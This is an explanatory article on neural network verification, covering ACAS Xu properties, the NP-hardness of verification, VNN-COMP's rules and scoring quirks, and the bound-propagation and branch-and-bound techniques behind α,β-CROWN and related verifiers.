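# Neural network verification competitions and what they show about progress

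## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. Engineers want such proofs when a rare error could do serious harm, such as when a network steers an aircraft or reads a medical scan. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a stated property of a network. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers on shared problems, and its results publicly record which properties they can prove or disprove and how fast.

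### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of fixed offsets $b$ (the biases), and applies an activation function to each result. Training sets the weights and biases, which together are the network's parameters. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

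$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active when its ReLU receives a positive number and inactive when it receives a negative one. Once we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to linear arithmetic.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

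$$0.24\,\text{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\text{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\text{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

It is not obvious from the weights what this network computes. Inputs of 3 and 2 give 3.049, and inputs of 4 and 9 give 9.026, so a reasonable guess is that it returns roughly the larger of its two inputs. Suppose someone needs the output to always be within 0.1 of the larger input.

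Whether the property holds depends on the range of inputs allowed. If both inputs lie between 1 and 10, the first two neurons are always active and the third is active only when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, which leaves two cases. The output is linear in each case, and calculating the extremes shows that the error stays between −0.006 and 0.0624. Two calculations therefore show that the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range. If the inputs can go down to 0, the property fails, because inputs of 10 and 0 make the second neuron inactive and give an output of 10.853.

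Every property in this field has the same two parts, a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general claim for a network $f$ as

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where $P$ picks out the inputs and $Q$ the allowed outputs. A counterexample is an input that satisfies $P$ and whose output violates $Q$.

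The form is general, but someone has to write down $P$ and $Q$, and for many tasks nobody can. No one has a formula for which pixel patterns show a dog, for example, and Bollig remarks that such a formula would probably make a network unnecessary. Researchers therefore often verify a weaker property that they can state exactly, usually local robustness, which means that no change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to a given input $x$ alters the network's classification.

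$$\forall x':\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number in the input, so for an image the condition allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The formula covers only the neighbourhood of one input. It also doesn't require the classification to be correct. A network that labels a picture of a dog as a cat, and gives the same label after every allowed change, is locally robust at that picture.

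### Testing, attack and proof

Testing means running the network on a finite number of inputs. In the small example, with inputs from 0 to 10, the violations fill just under 4% of the input square, so twenty random tests would all miss them nearly half the time. An attack is a deliberate search for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients. Attacks often succeed quickly, and a single success refutes the property. A failed attack leaves the question open, because the search may have missed a counterexample. Neither method can guarantee that errors are absent, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, but a proof can.

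The names of a verifier's verdicts are slightly confusing because they refer to whether a counterexample exists. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that one exists and the property is false. "Unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. Anyone can check a sat verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but no single run can confirm an unsat verdict, because it covers every input in the set.

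A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete, so they need a third answer, "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that first attacks the network and then computes guaranteed limits on its outputs. If the limits exclude every violation, it returns "unsat". If they are too loose to do so, the property may still be true, and the answer is "unknown". SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, estimates the range of outputs from sampled points and returns "unsat" when it sees no violation in that range. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". For a safety argument, an unknown is more useful than such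 a guess. The competition's scoring also discourages such guesses, giving no points for an unknown and a heavy penalty for a wrong verdict.

### The running example: ACAS Xu

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern on certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these networks to test a new verifier of the same name.

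Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and 13,305 parameters.

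Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The third says, in words, that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will not declare the situation clear of conflict. To make that precise they fixed a range for every input:

| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
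| Intruder's heading relative to own | at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 is exactly opposite |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The allowed outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. This is a modest requirement, because at these speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart. Even a network that ordered a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks Katz and colleagues tested, in a total of just under eight hours.

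Reluplex found counterexamples to other properties. One, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. On inspection, these failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, and people then have to decide which of the two to change. For property 8, which limits the advisories that may follow a "weak left", Reluplex searched for eleven hours and found an input on which the network contradicted the original table. This was an error in the network, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

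Reluplex also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points. At one of them, it found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change of at most 0.025 does so. The network's true margin at that point is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and an attack alone could have established only the upper bound.

### How hard the problem is

For a network with $n$ ReLU neurons, the obvious complete method is to try every combination of active and inactive neurons and solve the linear problem that each leaves. That means up to $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues argued that no shortcut is likely to work for every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. Nobody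 knows a method that solves every case of such a problem in time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then:

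- "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$;
- "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" becomes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y - z)$, which is 0 when all three are 0 and exactly 1 when at least one is 1;
- "and" becomes a sum over the clauses.

For a formula with three clauses, one can build a network whose output reaches 3 exactly when every clause is true. The formula has a solution if and only if the network can output 3, so a fast method for verifying all networks would also be a fast method for solving all formulas.

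There is a catch: network inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Set every input to one half, and each "or" above evaluates to 1 whatever the formula, so the network would report a solution where none exists. The construction needs an extra piece that forces the inputs to be 0 or 1, and the piece that Katz and colleagues proposed does not do this, as Sälzer and Lange showed. Their replacement is

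$$\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

which equals zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, the claim that solutions are quick to check, so the theorem stands. In fact they strengthened it, since the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. VNN-COMP has since put the construction to practical use. One of its benchmarks, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random formulas whose answers are known in advance, and so catches verifiers that return wrong verdicts.

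The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that some networks are as hard to analyse as the hardest formulas but not how often training produces such networks. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons into their active and inactive cases, the limits on the remaining neurons determined which case each was in. The theorem also applies to general-purpose solvers, but they did far worse than Reluplex. On eight simple properties, with four hours for each, two of the five general-purpose solvers tested solved none and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

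Typical verification problems can still be hard, and a network's size alone does not predict the difficulty. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which covers nearly the whole input range of one network, although that network is no larger than the other 44. Good results on one family of networks also do not guarantee good results on another. Theory leaves open how well a given verifier will do on many problems, so only experiments can show this.

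### Why the field holds competitions

When developers test their own verifier, they choose the networks, the properties, the time limits and the rivals' settings, so two papers can each report the fastest verifier without contradicting each other. Ladner and colleagues write that VNN-COMP aims to make existing approaches comparable, bring researchers together and help shape the field's direction. Each instance in the contest consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a set of related instances forms a benchmark. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances because the organisers pair each of the first four properties with all 45 networks and each of the other six with a single network.

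Some of the ACAS Xu instances originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within 116 seconds each. Proving all ten properties would still not show that ACAS Xu keeps aircraft apart, which is its purpose, because each property concerns a single run of a single network. In flight, the networks run every second, the aircraft turns, and each advisory depends on the last.

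Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed that whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, advisories followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. Working backwards from collisions, they still found flight paths on which the prototype lets the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. A verifier can therefore get every verdict right on the ACAS Xu benchmark while the system that the networks control remains unsafe.

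## How VNN-COMP is run and scored

An edition of VNN-COMP takes about five months. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited teams in February to enter a verifier or propose a benchmark, and set 30 June as the deadline for final programs. Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams had submitted thirteen verifiers by mid-July. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July.

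### From proposal to final run

Teams that enter a verifier may also propose benchmarks, and several do. On its website, VNN-COMP asks each proposer for the networks, the properties and a way of generating instances from a random seed. The organisers can then use a new seed to draw new instances for the final run, so entrants know the networks and the kind of property in advance but not the exact inputs. ACAS Xu is an exception, because its instances stay the same from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that participants had to choose their verifiers' settings before the organisers published the final instances.

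The entrants then vote on the proposed benchmarks. A benchmark that gets votes from at least half of the entrants joins the regular track, which produces the main ranking. Any other benchmark with at least one vote joins the extended track, which has its own ranking. In 2026, every proposed benchmark received at least one vote. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 with 245.

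Proposers also set the time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so a proposer has to choose between many short problems and a few long ones. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded the cap anyway:

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Instances | Total budget | Average limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 1,080 | 6.0 hours | 20 seconds |
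| CORA | classifying images | 180 | 1.5 hours | 30 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding collisions | 186 | 6.0 hours | 116 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 18 | 6.0 hours | 20 minutes |
| ml4acopf | running a power grid | 69 | 11.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| LinearizeNN | approximating a controller | 60 | 15.0 hours | 15 minutes |

The budget is a maximum, because a verifier that settles an instance early moves on to the next. A verifier that ran out of time on every instance in both tracks would occupy a machine for 147.5 hours. The organisers pay for the machines, and partly because of that cost, they published their evaluation software in 2026, which lets teams do practice runs on their own computers.

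The final runs take place on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team picks one of three types that cost about the same. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU. The similar cost makes the comparison roughly fair, because each team can choose the hardware that suits its method. In 2026, ten of the thirteen verifiers ran on the same type of GPU machine, including the top eight in the regular track.

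Verifiers also differ in how long they take to start. The organisers measure this on tiny networks and adjust each verifier's time limits to compensate. Start-up times in 2026 ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, a large difference when the limit is 20 seconds.

### The file formats

Every verifier has to read the same files. The networks come in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for storing layers and weights that most machine-learning software can read. The properties come in VNN-LIB, a format made for neural network verification. Its first version was a small part of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers.

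A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the conditions on inputs and outputs, it asks whether

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x))$$

For the third ACAS Xu property, the file gives the ranges of the five inputs and then the unwanted outcome, which is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. For local robustness, the file joins all the failures with "or" (the second class outscores the correct one, or the third does, and so on). A verifier must rule out all of them before it reports "unsat".

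A verifier that returns "sat" must also provide its counterexample. The organisers run the network on that input and ignore any output the verifier reported.

### Points and the price of guessing

A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is "sat" or "unsat", and a wrong one costs 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. Suppose that a verifier has not settled an instance but has a guess that is right with probability $p$. The expected number of points from submitting the guess is

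$$10p - 150(1-p) = 160p - 150$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds 150/160, or 0.9375. One wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones.

For "unsat" verdicts the real threshold is lower, because for most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. When verifiers disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that answered "sat". If it has a valid counterexample, every "unsat" on that instance is wrong, and if nobody has one, the "unsat" verdicts stand. Let $q$ be the probability that some rival finds a valid counterexample when one exists. A guess of "unsat" then earns 10 points unless the property is false and a rival exposes it, which makes a difference of 160 points:

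$$10 - 160\,q\,(1-p)$$

If rivals find half of the counterexamples that exist, guessing pays as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.875. If they find none, it always pays.

Some benchmarks also contain so few false properties that a verifier could score well by guessing. In LinearizeNN, 59 of the 60 properties hold. A program that always answered "unsat" would earn 590 points and lose 150, for a total of 440, or 73% of what the best verifiers earned.

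### What the normalised score measures

Points are not added up across benchmarks directly. The organisers first convert a verifier's points on each benchmark into a percentage of the highest total that any verifier reached there:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{points of this verifier}}{\text{points of the best verifier}}$$

The final result is the sum of the benchmark scores, which are scaled so that each benchmark counts equally. Without scaling, safeNLP's 1,080 instances would far outweigh the 12 in Cersyve, a benchmark on the safety of control systems. Scaling makes a single verdict worth 8.3 points on Cersyve and 0.09 on safeNLP.

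The conversion also removes all information about how much the verifiers solved. Take CIFAR-100, a 2026 benchmark of 200 image-classification instances. The first three columns of numbers below are the actual results of three verifiers, and the last three show what would have happened if every verifier had solved half as many:

| Verifier | Solved | Points | Score | Half solved | Points | Score |
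|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 160 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 80 | 800 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 158 | 1,580 | 98.8 | 79 | 790 | 98.8 |
| Bright | 122 | 1,220 | 76.2 | 61 | 610 | 76.2 |

The whole field could get twice as good or twice as bad and the scores would stay where they are.

The winning totals don't measure progress. α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won with 1566.9 points in 2025 and 2344.0 in 2026, but the maximum also rose from 1600 to 2400 because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. The winner's share of the maximum was 97.9% in 2025 and 97.7% in 2026, and neither percentage measures how many instances it solved.

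The number of points the winner lost depended largely on its rivals' results. Of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN missed in 2026, 38.5 came from ViT, a benchmark of small image-classifying transformers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, answered "unsat" on all 200 ViT instances, and nobody produced a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123, more than any tool apart from ACT, and scored 61.5.

Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the 2025 contest twice, once strictly and once with a small numerical tolerance. Under the tolerant count, 19 of the verifier NNV's verdicts on CIFAR-100 became wrong, and NNV lost first place on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN's overall score rose from 1566.9 to a perfect 1600.0, although it had the same 2,575 correct verdicts in both counts.

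Measuring progress would require the same instances and time limits each year, comparable hardware, and raw counts instead of percentages. Ladner and colleagues include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year among their ideas for future editions, as Kaulen and colleagues did the year before.

### The floor at zero

In the published tables for each benchmark, a verifier whose points are negative gets a score of 0. A wrong verdict can therefore lower its score by less than the 150 points assumed in the break-even calculation. This floor is not in the written rules.

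A score of 0 can hide a large number of wrong verdicts. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, returned 162 correct verdicts and 661 wrong ones on safeNLP, for a total of −97,530 points and a score of 0. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Across the whole regular track, Agate returned 955 wrong verdicts, including some on every benchmark where it had results, so its final score was also 0.

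SobolBox, which relies on sampled points, did far better in 2025 despite a record that was also very bad. It had 437 wrong verdicts under the tolerant count, but all except one were on two benchmarks, with 403 on safeNLP and 33 on SAT ReLU, the benchmark of encoded logical formulas. The floor raised its scores on these two from −501.6 and −485.0 to zero. SobolBox kept its points from seven other benchmarks and finished with 529.0. Without the floor, it would have finished with about −458.

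Once a verifier's total on a benchmark has reached zero, further wrong verdicts there don't lower its score. Under the strict count, SobolBox had 21 wrong verdicts on safeNLP and scored 64.4. Under the tolerant count it had 382 more, but it lost only those 64.4 points, out of a possible 1600 for the whole contest. A verifier that can't solve anything on a benchmark therefore can't lower its score by guessing, however unlikely its guesses are to be right.

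In 2026 no verifier found a valid counterexample on ViT or three other regular benchmarks, so the program that always answers "unsat" would have scored 100 on each of the four. With its 73 points from LinearizeNN, it would have had more than 470, beating SobolBox's 450.8 and finishing twelfth of fourteen. Without the floor, it would have lost about 880 points for its 662 wrong verdicts on safeNLP alone.

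The penalty for wrong verdicts can still change the ranking near the top. NeuralSAT finished fourth in 2026 with 1725.5 points, after 94 wrong verdicts reduced its scores on two benchmarks to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 94 instances, it would have scored 1865.6 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT with 1813.6.

A reasonable argument for the floor is that without it, one bug on one large benchmark would cancel a new team's entire result. But the floor also makes the ranking a poor guide to soundness, at least in the lower half. Someone choosing a verifier for safety work should look up its number of wrong verdicts, which the organisers publish separately.

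### How the rules have changed

The first edition, in 2020, had no ranking. SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London that entered two verifiers, described it as a friendly competition meant mainly to standardise and share benchmarks. The 2021 edition introduced common file formats, common hardware and a scoring system.

That system rewarded speed. VNN-COMP's published results and scoring program, *vnncomp2021 results*, gave two extra points to the fastest correct verifier on an instance and one to the second fastest. On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 6.4 seconds and got 12 points, Venus2 took 10.5 seconds and got 11, and the other correct verifiers got 10. Such small margins made it contentious how start-up time was measured. A verifier called ERAN started faster on benchmarks that did not need its GPU, and the organisers at first applied that shorter start-up time to all its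 runs. This made ERAN look a few seconds slower than it was on the GPU benchmarks, so it lost points. The organisers changed the calculation after presenting the results.

By 2025 VNN-COMP had dropped the speed bonus, so speed now matters only for finishing within the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu instance in 2026, for example, nnenum needed 1 second and NNV needed 98, and both earned 10 points.

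The 2021 competition also settled disagreements between verifiers by majority vote. This is risky because one verifier with a genuine counterexample can be right when all the others are wrong. In 2022 the organisers introduced a standard format for counterexamples, which lets them check a disputed "sat" by running the network. They also began requiring scripts that install and run each verifier automatically.

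After 2022, the organizers raised the penalty for a wrong verdict to its present 150 points. With a penalty of $c$ points, giving a verdict raises a tool's expected score only if the verdict is correct with probability above $c/(c+10)$. A higher penalty raises this threshold, but only modestly. The threshold is now 0.9375, and a penalty of 100 would put it at 0.909. The competition has had separate regular and extended tracks since 2024.

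The largest change in 2026 was a new version of VNN-LIB. The old version had no precise definition and no standard program for reading it, so each team wrote its own, and these programs differed in what they accepted. This had already caused trouble in 2021, when the organisers had to discard one verifier's results on a whole benchmark because it had misread the files. The old version also couldn't express properties that involve several runs of a network, such as monotonicity, which requires that raising a certain input from one run to the next never lowers a certain output.

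VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages, and it can describe properties of more than one network at once. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both the old and new versions of the format. Four of the six extended benchmarks came only in the new version, and between two and five of the thirteen verifiers scored points on each of those four. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

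## The method the winning verifiers share

α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, had already won in 2021 and 2022, and several of its strongest rivals now work in much the same way. They combine two techniques. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the values in each layer from the limits on the layer before, until it reaches the output. If the limits on the output are too loose to prove the property, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and computes tighter limits for each one.

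A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is large enough to show how this works:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ is at most 2.5. The property is true because $y$ never exceeds 2.

### From intervals to linear bounds

The simplest kind of bound propagation uses intervals. The sum and the difference of two numbers between −1 and 1 both lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns that range into 0 to 2, so the output lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but useless here, because 4 is more than 2.5. Intervals don't capture any dependence between neurons, so the calculation treats both neurons as able to reach 2 at once, although the first can do so only when $x_2$ is 1 and the second only when $x_2$ is −1.

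CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps some of these connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of numbers. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input $z$. If $l$ is at least 0, the neuron is always active and outputs $z$. If $u$ is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

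The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the example, $l$ is −2 and $u$ is 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is $z/2 + 1$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3, but that is still too high. When $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, each neuron outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5.

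In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, then repeats this for each earlier layer. The result is a single linear function of the inputs, whose extreme values over a box are easy to find.

The lower line gives a correct bound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For a lower limit on $y$, setting both slopes to 1 gives $2x_1$, which can be as low as −2. Setting both to 0 gives 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, and can stop at any moment without risking a false proof. It can't improve the upper limit of 3, because both neurons enter $y$ with positive weights and so that limit depends only on their upper lines.

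### Splitting into cases

At this point a verifier without branch and bound has to return "unknown", while one that uses it picks an unstable neuron and analyzes the neuron's two states separately.

If the first neuron is inactive, it outputs 0. Only the second neuron remains, and it can't exceed 2, so the property holds in this case. If the first neuron is active, it outputs exactly $x_1 + x_2$, but the second is still unstable and the limit is still 3. The verifier therefore splits the second neuron too:

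| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | not split | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 2 |
| active | active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |

These three cases cover every input, so the property is proved.

Each split also restricts the inputs, and plain CROWN ignores this. Suppose that a verifier needs an upper limit on $2x_1 + x_2$ in the case where $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 0. Over the whole box the limit is 3, but the input that reaches it, (1, 1), lies outside the case. The remedy is to add a term that can't be negative within the case. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

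$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is just $x_1$, so the limit falls from 3 to 1, which is the true maximum.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built this idea into bound propagation. Their method gives each split neuron its own $\beta$ and optimises these together with the slopes. They proved that, for fixed limits on the hidden neurons, the best values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the same bound as a linear programming solver, the slower general-purpose tool that earlier verifiers used. The $\beta$ terms also make the search complete. CROWN alone can't always detect when a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible. In β-CROWN, raising $\beta$ for such a combination tightens the bound without limit, which shows that no input can produce it.

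If a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller boxes. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so halving every range once gives 32 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, which would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers usually split neurons instead.

### Cutting planes and clipping

Splitting is one way to repair a loose bound. Another is to add facts that connect several neurons. Let $h$ be a neuron's output, and let $a$ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. An unstable ReLU is then exactly described by

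$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Problems of this form, in which some variables must be whole numbers, are called mixed integer programs. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier and gives CROWN's upper line again. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every true solution satisfies but some of these fractional solutions violate. In the example, the cutting plane $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ excludes the false solution with both outputs at 1.5 and proves the property without any split. Cutting planes this useful are hard to find in real networks.

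Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that general-purpose integer programming solvers quickly solved some instances on which specialised verifiers timed out. The solvers generated strong cuts first and explored few cases. Their method, GCP-CROWN, therefore runs such a solver on the CPU with branching switched off, so that it only looks for cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU continues branch and bound and adds each new cut to its bounds as it arrives.

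Integer programming solvers struggle with large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with neuron A active and neuron B inactive, it can add the inequality $a_A - a_B \le 0$, which rules out exactly that combination. Inequalities that involve few neurons rule out the most, so the most useful cuts come from proofs that depended on only a few splits.

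The newest addition, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, uses failed bounds to shrink the problem. In the example, the failed bound was $y \le x_1 + 2$. It already proves the property wherever $x_1$ is at most 0.5, so the verifier can discard those inputs and keep only the range from 0.5 to 1. On this smaller box, both neurons receive values between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes $0.8z + 0.4$. The new limit is

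$$y \;\le\; 1.6\,x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4$$

The property is proved, again with no split at all.

Zhou and colleagues call this version relaxed clipping because it always keeps the remaining inputs in a box. Complete clipping, which is more precise, uses the same inequalities to tighten the limits on individual hidden neurons directly. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN computed those limits once and did not update them, to save time. On one network with three hidden layers, recomputing them from scratch can take 10 seconds for each subproblem (a case in the search), while re-evaluating stored linear bounds on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

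### Why the cost can double with each neuron

Stable neurons need no splitting, so only the unstable ones add cases to check. With $U$ unstable neurons, there are up to $2^U$ combinations of states, so in the worst case each extra unstable neuron doubles the work. Branch and bound avoids most of these combinations only when its bounds are tight enough to settle a case early, as happened when the first neuron was inactive.

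GPUs help because bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, and a GPU can process thousands of subproblems at once when they differ only in a few fixed neurons. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel. Zhou and colleagues replaced their clipping routine with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and limited it to ten iterations per round. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their own routine, and the accuracy was similar.

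On a standard test, BaBSR, an older verifier based on linear programming, handled about one subproblem every two seconds. β-CROWN, choosing its splits by the same rule, handled about 2,250 per second, roughly 5,000 times as many. In the worst case, though, each unstable neuron doubles the number of subproblems, so thirteen more would cancel that speedup. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of subproblems: showing that ten of these neurons are in fact stable shrinks the worst case by a factor of 1,024.

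Training can have the same effect before verification starts. If the two neurons in the example each had a bias of 2, both would always be active, $y$ would equal $2x_1 + 4$, and a single pass would give its exact range. Some methods compute bounds during training and penalise the network when the bounds are loose, which tends to leave fewer unstable neurons. The developers of CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, offer one such method.

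Training a network to resist attacks can make it robust on most images, but proving this can still take an extensive search. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained on attacked images. For 76.5% of the test images, the classifier was correct and their attack failed to change its answer. CROWN alone proved robustness for only 1.0% of the images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%, taking about 21 seconds per image.

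### What each addition gained

The oval20 benchmark, named after the group behind the OVAL verifier, gives the clearest record of these steps. It contains robustness properties for three small image classifiers. These are the published averages for 100 properties of one of them, with a limit of one hour each:

| Verifier | What it adds | Time (seconds) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
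| BaBSR | linear programming with branch and bound | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | bound propagation on a GPU, optimised slopes | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | split constraints | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule | better choice of neurons to split | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | cutting planes | 4 | 2,581 | 0% |

The first two rows come from those verifiers' own developers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran the same code with and without cuts. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, though, so three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in β-CROWN's average. The cuts helped mainly by settling a few very hard properties. On the deepest of the three networks, where β-CROWN had no timeouts, the cuts reduced the average time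 only from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds, and the number of subproblems rose from 41 to 111.

The early rows also show that computing tight bounds is not always the best use of time. BaBSR examined few subproblems and spent a long time on each. Its successors worked faster, examined hundreds of times as many, and solved more properties. Adding cutting planes then reduced the number of subproblems while keeping the computation on the GPU.

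Zhou and colleagues measured clipping on three competition benchmarks with few inputs. LSNC concerns the stability of neural controllers, and NN4Sys covers networks used inside databases and other computer systems. The first number in each cell is the number of subproblems, in millions, and the second is the total time in seconds:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
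|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 / 281 | 2.6 / 150 | 1.5 / 169 |
| LSNC | 142.3 / 115 | 66.4 / 98 | 5.3 / 84 |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 / 1,581 | 2.3 / 1,166 | 2.1 / 2,846 |

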